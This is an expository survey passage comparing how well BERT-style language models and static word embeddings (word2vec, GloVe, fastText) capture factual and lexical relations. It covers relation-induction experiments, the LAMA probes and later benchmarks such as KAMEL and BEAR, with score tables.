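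### How the word vectors judged a pair

The first static-embedding method in the comparison was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates true from false pairs with a flat boundary. Its input was the subject's vector, the object's vector and their entry-by-entry product, a combination from Vu and Shwartz (2018), *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*. Without the product, a linear classifier only adds a score for the subject to a score for the object, so it can learn that Paris is a city and France a country but not that the two belong together.

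The second competitor was a probabilistic model of offsets. Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert (2017) introduced it in *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* and published it the following year as *Relation Induction in Word Embeddings Revisited* (2018). It scores a pair with subject vector s and object vector t by

[f(s | subject) / f(s)] · [f(t | object) / f(t)] · [f(t − s | true pair) / f(t − s | random match)],

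where each f is a probability density based on a Gaussian, or bell curve. The first two factors measure whether the words are of the right type, here a city and a country. The last asks whether their offset looks more like those of true pairs than like those between randomly matched cities and countries. If a relation has no consistent offset, this factor stays close to 1 and the model falls back on the types. The Gaussian model learns from true pairs only, whereas the SVM trained on the same true and false pairs as BERT.

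Both competing methods used the standard word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of Google News and GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. For each relation, Bouraoui and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs and tested on the other 10%. They added five false pairs for every true test pair: one reversed, two with the wrong object, one from another relation and one random.

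### What the scores were

The experiment measures success by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that are true) and recall (the share of true pairs that the model accepts):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

With five false pairs for each true one, a model that accepts everything has a precision of one sixth and an F1 of 29%. A model that recognizes only the types and their order, say city first and country second, would accept the true pair and the two false pairs with the wrong object, giving it a precision of one third and an F1 of 50%. A model can therefore score near 50% without knowing any specific fact.

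| Collection | Best BERT variant | Gaussian, word2vec | Gaussian, GloVe | Best SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 77.0 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 57.5 |
| DiffVec | 54.4 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 42.4 |
| BATS | 50.8 | 66.6 | 58.8 | 50.4 |

BERT scores slightly higher than the static vectors on Google, slightly lower on DiffVec and much lower on BATS. The two small differences mean little, because a change of protocol alone moved the word2vec scores by up to 2.6 points. In Bouraoui and colleagues' 2017 paper, which used ten-fold cross-validation, the same Gaussian model with the same word2vec vectors scored 75.6 on Google, 54.6 on DiffVec and 68.2 on BATS.

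The totals also depend on the mix of relations. The next table averages Bouraoui and colleagues' scores for individual relations for two methods, the Gaussian model with word2vec vectors and the BERT variant that uses the most confident prediction from 100 templates.

| Family | Relations | Gaussian | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, morphological | 9 | 71.9 | 68.2 |
| Google, meaning | 5 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
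| DiffVec, morphological | 6 | 79.1 | 24.5 |
| DiffVec, lexical | 4 | 67.2 | 44.3 |
| DiffVec, causal and commonsense | 23 | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| BATS, morphological | 20 | 73.1 | 34.0 |
| BATS, lexical | 10 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| BATS, encyclopedic | 10 | 64.8 | 72.2 |

BERT beat the Gaussian model on all ten encyclopedic relations in BATS and on 22 of the 23 causal and commonsense relations in DiffVec. It trailed by one point on the other, the relation between things and what they express. Each BATS relation has only about five true pairs in its test set, so a small difference on one relation is unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain 32 wins out of 33. BERT was ahead on seven of the 14 lexical relations but behind on all four of those in DiffVec, sometimes by wide margins.

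BERT's low total on BATS comes from the morphological relations, which make up half the collection. On the other half, BERT averages 65 and the Gaussian model averages 60.

### Why morphology went so badly

BERT scored below 29 on several morphological relations, which is worse than accepting every pair would have scored. Bouraoui and colleagues attribute this to their templates. People rarely write that *accepts* is a form of *accept*, so the search mostly finds sentences in which two forms of a word happen to occur together. A sentence such as "He walked home after a long walk" becomes nonsense when *accepted* and *accept* replace *walked* and *walk*, even though the pair is correct. Such templates can't separate correct pairs from incorrect ones, regardless of what the model has learned about verbs.

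This explanation is plausible, since language models handle word forms well when they write. Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps also reproduced GPT-J's superlatives for more than nine adjectives in ten, which suggests that a language model can hold such relations in an accessible form. But the explanation doesn't account for how much BERT's scores vary between datasets. BERT scored 67.6 on the past-tense relation in the Google set and no more than 36.7 on any past-tense relation in BATS or DiffVec. Its score on superlatives was 86.6 in Google and 53.3 in BATS. Templates for the same relation should be about equally hard to find in each dataset, and Bouraoui and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

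### Mined and hand-written templates

The choice of template also affected results for factual relations. Bouraoui and colleagues repeated the test on four relations, using one short hand-written template for each, such as "* is the capital of *".

| Relation | BERT, hand-written | BERT, mined | Gaussian, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital (Google) | 51.4 | 89.5 | 78.1 |
| Country and currency (Google) | 46.2 | 93.6 | 82.3 |
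| Item and location (DiffVec) | 28.6 | 54.2 | 28.1 |
| Concealment (DiffVec) | 25.7 | 52.7 | 42.1 |

With the hand-written templates, BERT would have clearly lost to word vectors on three of the four relations and tied on the other. A researcher who saw only those results could have concluded that word vectors hold more knowledge about capitals and currencies than BERT. Comparing hand-written with mined templates somewhat exaggerates the benefit of mining, because the mined version combines 100 templates and the hand-written version has only one. Bouraoui and colleagues suspect that BERT also struggles with very short sentences.

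Results for colours show the same sensitivity. BERT completed "The color of the carrot is" and four similar sentences with *yellow* or *white* every time. With mined templates and fine-tuning, it scored 76.5 on the colour relation in BATS, slightly above the Gaussian model's 75.6.

### Does BERT hold more factual knowledge?

Bouraoui and colleagues conclude that BERT captures commonsense and factual knowledge "to a greater extent than word vectors". BERT was trained on much less text than the word vectors, so the amount of training text does not explain its advantage. Its original training text, Wikipedia and books, has about 3.3 billion words. The word2vec vectors were trained on about 30 times as much text, and the GloVe vectors on about 250 times as much.

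The 2017 paper by Bouraoui and colleagues gives a rough measure of that advantage, because they also trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on English Wikipedia alone, then about 2 billion words. With word2vec, the Gaussian model's F1 fell from 75.6 to 71.4 on Google, from 54.6 to 50.0 on DiffVec and from 68.2 to 66.5 on BATS. With GloVe, it fell by about 10 points on each dataset. BERT's lead on facts would probably have been larger if the static vectors had been trained on a corpus the size of BERT's.

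The difference in supervision is a more serious problem. Fine-tuning could adjust all of BERT's parameters, and it used up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences per relation, selected partly using BERT. The word vectors stayed fixed, and the models built on them were given only the word pairs. The false training pairs do not seem to explain the difference in results, because the SVM was also trained on them and still did worse than the Gaussian model, which was not. But no static model was given anything comparable to the templates, and Bouraoui and colleagues did not test how well a BERT without pre-training would do after the same fine-tuning.

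BERT scored around 90 on capitals and currencies, far above the 50 that a model would get by recognizing types alone. Fine-tuning on about 45 pairs is very unlikely to have taught it the capitals of countries outside those pairs, so these scores are good evidence that it learned such facts in pre-training. The commonsense results are weaker evidence, because the Gaussian model's average of 53 is little better than recognizing types would give, and BERT's 62 could partly reflect better judgement of which kinds of things can fill a template.

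A better method might also have found more relational knowledge in the word vectors. The 2017 paper includes a second model, which replaces the fixed offset with a linear map from subject to object. On three of the four relations with more than a thousand examples, it ranked true pairs much better than the Gaussian model did. Its mean average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 on hypernyms, such as (animal, dog), compared with 0.75 for the Gaussian model, and 0.94 compared with 0.74 on objects and their actions. BERT won on objects and their actions by 57.8 to 50.2, one of its 22 wins in DiffVec, but the linear map might have reversed that result. On the fourth large relation, between verbs and their nouns, such as (approve, approval), the map did slightly worse than the Gaussian model. It also usually did worse on BATS relations, which have 50 pairs each.

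The experiment supports the conclusion that a fine-tuned BERT with well-chosen sentences recognizes facts better than these two methods can with word vectors. BERT therefore probably holds more factual knowledge than the word vectors, but how much more is unknown.

### Later studies of lexical relations

Later supervised studies mostly use a different task, in which a classifier assigns a word pair to one of several lexical relations or to none. In *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2021) trained the same kind of small neural network either on GloVe or fastText vectors for the two words, combined in various ways, or on a single vector for the pair from RelBERT, a language model they fine-tuned to give similarly related pairs similar vectors. The table gives the best result for each type of input on five standard datasets,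 as micro-averaged F1, which here equals the share of correct answers. The majority baseline is calculated from the number of test pairs in each class.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Word vectors | RelBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 45.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| K&H+N | 46.9 | 95.1 | 97.1 |
| ROOT09 | 49.1 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| CogALex-V | 71.8 | 79.2 | 87.0 |
| EVALution | 27.0 | 58.3 | 70.5 |

Word vectors and the language model score nearly the same on the first three datasets, where word vectors already answer about nine in ten questions correctly, leaving little room for a difference. The language model does better on CogALex-V and EVALution, which include synonyms and antonyms. These relations are difficult to identify from word vectors because opposites such as *hot* and *cold* occur near much the same words. Most test pairs in CogALex-V are unrelated, so the gap there is larger than it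 looks in the table. When F1 is averaged over the classes so that each counts equally, word vectors score 51.9 and RelBERT scores 71.2. The follow-up paper *RelBERT* (2023) reports a similar pattern, with its large model beating word vectors on every dataset except BLESS.

Unlike the word vectors, RelBERT was fine-tuned on labelled examples of 79 relations, including hypernymy, which gave it an advantage here. Ushio and colleagues therefore retrained it without the hypernym examples. Its overall scores changed by at most one point, so it had not simply memorized the relations in its training set.

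In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with fastText under conditions closer to equal. They averaged BERT's hidden states, without fine-tuning, to give each word one fixed vector. These vectors and fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia covered the same 100,000 words and went into the same classifier, which sorted 10,000 word pairs into synonyms, antonyms, hypernym pairs, part-whole pairs and unrelated words.

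| Language | Random vectors | fastText | BERT, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.3 | 66.0 | 72.2 |
| German | 51.2 | 60.1 | 68.2 |

Every way of averaging tested with the English and German BERTs beat fastText, so BERT's lead of 6 to 8 points doesn't depend on picking the best version. The random vectors contain nothing about a word except its identity, yet they score far above the 20% that guessing among five equally common classes would give. The classifier must have learned which words tend to appear in which relation, for example that a pair containing *animal* is probably a hypernym pair. Researchers call this lexical memorization, and it inflates the scores of both kinds of model. In English, fastText scores 19 points above the random vectors and BERT scores 25 above them. In German, the margins are 9 and 17.

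Language models do not always outperform static embeddings. Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, trained classifiers to predict an object's usual room, the whole that a part belongs to, and the action that involves an object. They scored how closely the predictions matched the real associations, from 0 to 1. For rooms, BERT reached 0.78 and fastText 0.70. For parts, GloVe reached 0.65 and beat almost every language model, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J at 0.62. For actions, the language models were only slightly ahead.

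How the vectors were read made more difference than which model was used. When Henlein and Mehler used cosine similarity instead of a classifier, the room scores fell to 0.43 for the smaller BERT and 0.30 for fastText. They also blanked out the words that link a part to its whole and tested which of several candidates BERT-large would fill in. It favored *used by*, which may help explain why the language models had trouble with parts.

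## Choosing the right fact from a list of answers

Asking a language model for a fact, without examples or further training, tests what it has learned more directly than relation induction does. LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) is a widely used test of this kind. Its first results suggested that BERT stores facts remarkably well. Two years later, fastText vectors scored slightly higher than BERT on a modified version, although the method used with them ignored what the question asked about its subject.

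### How LAMA asks for facts

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took facts from four sources and counted a fact as known if the model correctly filled the blank in a sentence expressing it, such as "Dante was born in ___."

| Source | Content | Size | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | Wikidata facts matched to Wikipedia sentences | 34,039 facts, 41 relations | 32.3 |
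| Google-RE | births and deaths | 5,527 facts, 3 relations | 10.5 |
| ConceptNet | common sense | 11,458 facts, 16 relations | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | quiz-like questions, reworded with a blank | 305 questions | 17.4 |

The comparison with static vectors uses the T-REx part, whose facts come from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each of the 41 relations and took at most 1,000 facts per relation. Every answer had to be a single token in the vocabulary of every tested model, which left about 21,000 possible answers to each question. This rule excludes long and rare names, which is one of several weaknesses that successors such as *BEAR* (2024) were designed to fix.

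The scores in the table are precision at one (P@1), the percentage of questions for which the model ranks the correct answer first. Petroni and colleagues average it within each relation and then across relations. On T-REx, the majority baseline, which always gives the most frequent answer for the relation, scores 22.0. BERT-large scores 74.5 on the two one-to-one relations, which include capitals, but 24.3 on many-to-many relations.

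Its average of 32.3 was close to the 33.8 of a relation extraction system, a program trained to pull triples out of sentences. That system had received both the sentences that state the facts and generous help with matching names. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on ever larger corpora "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases".

Petroni and colleagues did not include static word vectors among their baselines, though their analysis gave a reason to try them. BERT-large tended to be right more often when the static vectors of the subject and object were similar. They also cautioned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts.

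### Finding the type and ranking within it

BERT-large completed "JDK is developed by" with *IBM*, followed by *Intel*, *Microsoft*, *HP* and *Nokia*. The correct answer was *Oracle*, but all five predictions are technology companies. For the country where *The Sharon Cuneta Show* was created, its top predictions were *Manila*, *Philippines*, *February* and *December*. Answering such a question requires both finding the right type of answer and choosing the right one within that type.

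Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, isolated the second ability with typed querying. For each relation, they collected every object that appears as a correct answer in the test and made the model choose from that list. They had translated LAMA into 53 languages to test mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and found that unrestricted answers were a poor measure of what it knew. For example, mBERT completed "was born in" with years, whereas the English BERT gave cities. A fixed French template also suits some countries better than others, regardless of the facts, because French uses a different preposition before each of *Chypre*, *Mexique* and *Inde*.

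A list of candidates also allows answers of several tokens. For each candidate, Kassner and colleagues put one blank per token into the template and average the tokens' log probabilities. On multi-token answers, mean P@1 across the languages was 3% without candidate lists and 17% with them.

### One question, scored by BERT and by fastText

Typed querying made it possible to give static vectors the same test. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, compared BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERTs, with fastText vectors that they trained on Wikipedia. Since BERT's training text was Wikipedia and a collection of books, the two models learned from fairly similar material. For a candidate c made up of k tokens, the scores are

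BERT: (1/k) · Σ log p(token i of c fills blank i | template with k blanks)

fastText: cos(e(subject), e(c)),

where e averages the vectors of a name's tokens. The highest-scoring candidate is the answer in both cases.

The table below uses the question of which company Steve Wozniak works for. Its numbers are invented, but BERT did answer *CBS* and fastText did answer *Apple Inc.* Theーname *Apple Inc.* takes three tokens, counting the full stop.

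| Candidate | BERT's token probabilities | Mean log probability | Cosine with *Steve Wozniak* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.20 |
| Apple Inc. | 0.0001, 0.01, 0.3 | −5.0 | 0.60 |
| IBM | 0.005 | −5.3 | 0.45 |

BERT's last step is also a search for the nearest vector, because it compares the hidden state at the blank with a vector for each token. But BERT computes that hidden state from the whole sentence, while the fastText rule uses only the subject's name. The fastText cosines would therefore stay the same if the sentence were "Steve Wozniak has never worked for".

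Dufter and colleagues print a sample of questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. These are some of them.

| Question | Correct | BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence is the capital of | Tuscany | Italy | Tuscany |
| Canberra is the capital of | Australia | Australia | Queensland |
| Internet Explorer is developed by | Microsoft | Microsoft | Google |
| Kenny G plays | saxophone | guitar | saxophone |
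| Nat King Cole plays | piano | piano | saxophone |
| Malta maintains diplomatic relations with | Italy | Italy | Malta |

FastText's mistakes are mostly close associates of the subject. The last one happens because Malta is on the list of candidates, and any vector has a cosine of 1 with itself. FastText makes the same mistake in the sample for Afghanistan's neighbors, Ukraine's neighbors and Vienna's twin cities. Testers usually exclude the words in an analogy question from the possible answers, and doing so here would have raised fastText's score on these relations.

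### Names that give the answer away

Some LAMA questions are easy to guess without knowing the fact. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report that BERT correctly predicted French as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, but predicted Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, whose surname sounds Italian. They therefore made a harder subset, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), by applying two filters.

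1. Delete a question if the subject's name contains the answer, as *Apple Watch* contains *Apple*. This removes 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. For questions about a person's language, nationality, or place of birth or death, ask BERT what each part of the name suggests, for example in which language *Jean* is a common name. Delete the question if the correct answer is among BERT's top three guesses for any part.

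When answers were not restricted to a list, BERT-base scored 29.2 on LAMA and 20.2 on LAMA-UHN. Some of this drop comes from how LAMA-UHN was built, since its second filter removes questions that BERT's own associations would help it answer.

### The effect of vocabulary size

How BERT compares with fastText depends on the size of fastText's vocabulary. Dufter and colleagues trained fastText on Wikipedia text tokenized first with the vocabularies of the two BERT models and then with new vocabularies of up to a million entries.

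| Model | Vocabulary | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| BERT-base | 30,000 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 36.3 | 27.4 |
| fastText | BERT's 30,000 | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| fastText | new, 30,000 | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| fastText | new, 120,000 | 34.3 | 25.0 |
| fastText | new, 250,000 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| fastText | new, 500,000 | 39.9 | 31.8 |
| fastText | new, 1,000,000 | 41.2 | 33.4 |

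With the same vocabulary, BERT scores almost 13 points higher than fastText. FastText matches BERT when its vocabulary grows to half a million entries and scores 1.6 points higher at a million, when it has more parameters than BERT-base.

A small vocabulary hurts static embeddings because it splits most names into pieces. The pieces of *Wozniak* also occur in unrelated names, so averaging their vectors obscures the corpus's information about Wozniak himself. A large vocabulary gives many more names their own vectors. When both models used BERT's vocabulary, fastText's accuracy fell as the number of tokens in the subject rose, while BERT's stayed about the same. BERT's layers can evidently combine the pieces into a representation specific to the name.

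Dufter and colleagues don't explain why the two fastText versions with 30,000 entries differ by more than 10 points. LAMA's selection of answers is a likely cause. Petroni and colleagues kept only answers that are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary, so a new vocabulary of the same size probably splits many of them.

Whole-name vectors help BERT, as we would expect if its small vocabulary holds it back. Poerner and colleagues took entity vectors, each of which stands for one Wikipedia page instead of a word, and learned a linear map that converts them into inputs BERT can use. In a question about Jean Marais, for example, they placed his vector next to his name, without training BERT any further. BERT-base's score rose from 29.2 to 36.2 on LAMA and from 20.2 to 31.1 on LAMA-UHN. These gains don't come from vocabulary alone, because the entity vectors also contain information from Wikipedia's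 links. Ri, Yamada and Tsuruoka (2021), in *mLUKE*, added vectors for 1.2 million entities to an existing multilingual transformer and trained it further on Wikipedia. The resulting model produced correct facts more often when it answered with an entity than when it answered in word pieces.

FastText's lead over BERT grows from 1.6 to 2.7 points on LAMA-UHN. Dufter and colleagues take this as a sign that misleading names affect fastText less. But the person-name filter removes questions based on BERT's guesses, not fastText's, which alone could explain an increase of about one point. FastText also loses nearly 8 points on this harder set, so it benefits from helpful names as well.

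A lead of 1.6 points is small, and it was measured on 41 relations with only one template each. Bouraoui and colleagues' experiment with mined templates showed how much BERT's results can change with the wording. It is safer to conclude that the two models rank candidates about equally well.

### Nine other languages, and the energy used

Dufter and colleagues repeated the test in nine more languages, comparing mBERT with separate fastText vectors for each language. The table gives fastText's score with the largest vocabulary.

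| Language | Majority baseline | mBERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.9 | 17.2 | 31.7 |
| Finnish | 21.3 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
| German | 22.3 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| Hebrew | 22.9 | 17.5 | 33.7 |
| Japanese | 21.3 | 15.1 | 27.0 |
| Korean | 21.7 | 18.9 | 31.5 |
| Spanish | 21.6 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| Thai | 23.7 | 13.5 | 31.8 |
| Turkish | 23.5 | 33.8 | 36.1 |

FastText beats mBERT in all nine languages, by 1 point in German and by 18 in Thai. In six of them, mBERT scores below the majority baseline. The large gaps probably reflect mBERT's weakness more than any general advantage of static vectors, since mBERT covers 104 languages with one network and a vocabulary of 110,000 tokens. Kassner and colleagues found that in 32 of their 53 languages, mBERT reached less than 60% of its English score on the same facts. A BERT trained only on Thai would have been a fairer comparison.

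Training the English fastText vectors took 5 hours on one server and about 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. For BERT, Dufter and colleagues cite an estimate of 79 hours and 1,507 kilowatt-hours, about 300 times as much electricity. They argue that researchers should test baselines that need this little compute before crediting a compute-heavy model with a special ability.

### BERT's default answers

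BERT repeats the same answers more than fastText does. It wrongly predicted *guitar* for both Kenny G and the fiddle player Stuart Duncan, and it answered most questions about musical genre with *jazz*. The average relation has 151 candidates, of which BERT used 85 at least once and fastText used 119. When Dufter and colleagues removed the questions whose correct answer is the most frequent one for its relation, BERT's score fell from 39.6 to 35.7, while fastText's rose from 41.2 to 42.5. Part of BERT's original score therefore came from defaulting to answers that are often correct.

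Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, traced these defaults to the templates. They built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which each relation's correct answers appear equally often. Without a list of answers to choose from, BERT-large scored 30.4 on LAMA and 16.5 on the new test. In the new test, a relation's five most common correct answers covered only 8% of its questions, but BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52%. They also blanked out the subject, leaving only the template. In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6.

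This could mean that BERT stores little about individual subjects, or that a strong default answer hides what it does store. A result from Kassner and colleagues supports the second possibility. When asked where something was created, mBERT tended to predict Italy if the query was in Italian and Germany if it was in German. Taking the most common answer across languages cancelled some of these biases and raised mBERT's score on LAMA from 35.0 to 41.1 without changing the model. The score from a single template therefore understates what mBERT has stored, and the same is probably true of BERT.

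### Is BERT's recall only association?

Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may answer these questions much as fastText does. It would learn during pre-training which names go together, then pick the name of the right type most strongly associated with the one in the question. If so, calling BERT a knowledge base overstates what it has learned, because an association between *Canberra* and *Australia* doesn't include the fact that one is the capital of the other. The two models' similar scores fit this view, as does the correlation Petroni and colleagues found between BERT's accuracy and the similarity of static vectors.

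However, similar scores are weak evidence of a similar method. If both models relied on the same associations, they should mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Dufter and colleagues don't report how often they do, but the models' typical mistakes differ, which suggests that the overlap is far from complete. BERT's 13-point lead with equal vocabularies also shows that its layers contribute something that averaged static vectors lack, even if it is only a better representation of the name.

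LAMA also doesn't directly test whether a model can give different answers to different questions about the same subject, which is the ability that separates a fact from an association. Suppose a painter was born in Antwerp, worked in Madrid and died in Rome, and all three cities are on each list of answers. fastText ranks the cities in the same order for every question, so it can get at most one of the three right. Many people are born, work and die in places that are closely linked to them, so a method based on association can still score well on average. A stricter test would use only subjects for which two relations have different answers of the same type.

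### Who supplies the type?

The other objection is that typed querying does part of the task for fastText by supplying only candidates of the right type. Without a list, the nearest neighbour of *Florence* would probably be another Italian city, and nothing in the method would direct it towards a region. BERT-base got 31.1% of the T-REx answers right when choosing from about 21,000 tokens, so the list adds only about 8 points to its score. Dufter and colleagues accept this objection, writing that BERT may still be the better model for the whole task, since they assumed perfect typing and tested only the ranking.

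Ranking answers of the right type requires knowledge of the particular subject, whereas anyone who understands the phrase "is the capital of" can work out the type without having heard of Canberra. Cao and colleagues showed that these two parts are separable by placing ten example facts before each question. BERT-large's score rose from 30.4 to 36.2, almost entirely because it found the right type more often. Among candidates of the correct type, the right answer moved up in 33% of cases, moved down in 31% and kept its rank in the rest.

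Static vectors can also be given the answer type through examples, using the classifier in the LRCos rule for analogy questions. Dufter and colleagues' method amounts to LRCos with a perfect classifier. They did not test a version with a trained classifier and no candidate lists, which would have shown how much of the 41.2% depends on perfect type information.

Typed querying is thus a reasonable way to compare what the two models have learned about individual people, places and things. It is a poor way to predict which would answer more questions in practice, because a user who asks for a fact rarely has a list of possible answers.

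### A repeat with word senses

*Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2022) is the closest thing to a repeat. It used BERT-large and replaced words with senses from WordNet, a dictionary database that separates, for example, the animal *mouse* from the computer *mouse*. Loureiro and Jorge gave each sense a static vector, computed from BERT's own hidden states, and added these vectors to BERT's vocabulary. They then compared a nearest-neighbour search among the sense vectors with BERT's answers to fill-in-the-blank sentences. Every question had 4,960 candidate senses, with no restriction by type. The table shows P@1 for two sets of sense vectors, LMMS and ARES.

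| Source of the facts | Questions | LMMS, nearest | LMMS, BERT | ARES, nearest | ARES, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 1,757 | 26.1 | 21.2 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| Wikidata | 136 | 8.1 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| ConceptNet | 1,032 | 3.1 | 10.2 | 4.0 | 9.7 |

The nearest-neighbour search does well on WordNet's relations, such as opposites and kinds of things, which link words of similar meaning. With ARES vectors, it is slightly less accurate on first answers but places the correct answer in the top ten more often (59% of cases compared with 47%). On common sense, BERT with a full sentence is clearly better. The difference on Wikidata is only five or six questions. Because the nearest-neighbour search had to find the type without help, these results are consistent with the objection to typed querying. They are weaker evidence about word2vec or fastText, since the static vectors here came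 from BERT.

### What happens with larger models

Nobody appears to have rerun the fastText comparison with a language model larger than BERT. The closest substitute uses, in place of static vectors, the raw co-occurrence counts that such vectors summarize. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested GPT-J and three smaller models on LAMA's T-REx questions. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte corpus. As a baseline, Kang and Choi ranked the candidate answers by the number of Pile documents that mention both the subject and the candidate.

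With typed candidates, this count chose the right answer about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. The figure is not comparable with fastText's 41.2%, because Kang and Choi averaged over questions instead of relations and used only part of the test. But the result extends the earlier finding to a model more than 50 times the size of BERT-base, since a method that ignores the relation can still match it when all the candidates are of the right type.

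GPT-J's errors did not all follow the counts, though. In 38% of them, the wrong answer had the higher count. For example, GPT-J named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs, and Google occurs with Bell Labs in more documents. In the other 62%, the correct answer had the higher count or the two answers were tied.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher overall, but they too did worse on facts whose subject and object rarely occur together. Kang and Choi regard this as a bias towards co-occurrence that larger size does not remove. The pattern could also arise without such a bias. Documents that state a fact normally contain both names, so a model that learned facts only from explicit statements would also do worse on rarely mentioned ones.

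Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found a way to distinguish factual association from word co-occurrence. They invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion, then fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on them in one of two forms. The first stated each fact outright in ten wordings. The second stated it indirectly, for example by assigning a colour to each of several cities and then saying that the capital of Andoria has the colour assigned to Copperton. In the indirect form, the right city occurs with the country no more often than the wrong ones do.

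| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), trained on | Direct question | Multiple choice | Reversed question | Two facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 100 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| Indirect statements | 100 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 92.5 |

Both versions answer direct questions perfectly, so a test like LAMA could not distinguish them. But after training on plain statements, the models gave *Copperton* almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "is", and fastText's cosines behave the same way. The 70-billion-parameter Llama showed the same weakness, scoring 42.5% on multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues studied a few new facts learned in fine-tuning, and suggest that pre-training may work better because it presents common facts in many more forms. Their experiment shows that a correct answer to a direct question cannot rule out that a model stores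 the fact as a mere association, but it doesn't establish that large models store the capital of France that way.

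## Fact benchmarks after LAMA and the scores of newer models

The comparison between BERT and fastText uses LAMA, and some LAMA scores reflect how the test was built more than what a model has learned. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik list five faults in LAMA and offer a replacement. Language models score between 11% and 67% on the new test, where random guessing would score just under 5%. The test would also work for static vectors, but nobody appears to have published a score for them.

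### Five faults in LAMA

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Every answer must be a single token | One version of BERT splits *Togo* in two, so *Togo* can't be an answer |
| Only one answer counts as correct | Germany borders both Poland and Denmark, but LAMA accepts only *Poland* |
| Some answers are far too common | *Antarctica* is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents |
| Many subjects are obscure | Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, both near Antarctica |
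| The test assumes a model that fills blanks | GPT-2 and Llama can only continue a text |

The single-token rule would exclude 32% of the names of 194 UN member countries for the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, and 88% for RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT.

The second fault probably affects fewer questions. In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) count 1,035 of LAMA's 31,479 questions, or about 3%, as having several recorded answers. The true share may be higher, because Wikidata doesn't record every correct answer.

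Questions about obscure subjects, such as small Antarctic islands, favour models trained on Wikipedia, because few other texts mention those subjects. Dufter and colleagues compared BERT and fastText models that were both trained on Wikipedia, so this advantage matters less for their result than for comparisons with GPT-2, which was trained on other web pages.

### WikiUNI and KAMEL

Cao and colleagues used WikiUNI, a test with a balanced distribution of answers, to show how often BERT falls back on default answers. However, seven of the test's 41 relations supply more than half of its questions.

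KAMEL fixes more of the faults. It has 234 relations with 200 test questions each, allows answers of any length, and accepts alternative names, such as *USA* for *United States of America*. A question can have up to ten correct answers. Kalo and Fichtel showed causal models the expected format by putting up to ten solved questions about the same relation before each new one. The model then generated its answer. With this method, OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, reached an F1 of 53% on LAMA but only 18% on KAMEL. On the 40 relations the two tests share, it reached only 24% on KAMEL, so the added relations explain little of the gap.

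KAMEL still has some of this skew. OPT-13B did best on animal breeds, at 93%, because most of the animals are Thoroughbred racehorses. *Antarctica* is again a common answer for continents. Always giving the most frequent answer scores 9.7%. KAMEL also excludes masked models such as BERT, which can't write out an answer.

### How BEAR ranks complete sentences

BEAR compares the probabilities that a model assigns to complete sentences. The model doesn't have to produce an answer, so the test works with both masked and causal models.

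1. Take a template, such as "The capital of X is Y", and fill in the subject and a candidate answer. Do this for every candidate on the relation's list.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each sentence. For a causal model, this is Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it). For a masked model, it is Σ log p(token t | the rest of the sentence), with one token hidden at a time. Researchers call this second sum a pseudo-log-likelihood because it isn't the logarithm of a true sentence probability.
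3. Count the item as correct if the true sentence has the highest value.
4. Repeat with two more templates and average the three accuracies.

Wiland and colleagues illustrate the ranking with four candidates for the capital of Uganda. The last column below shows their values converted into shares that add up to 100%.

| Candidate | Log-likelihood of the sentence | Share among the four |
|---|---|---|
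| Kampala | −6.2 | 65% |
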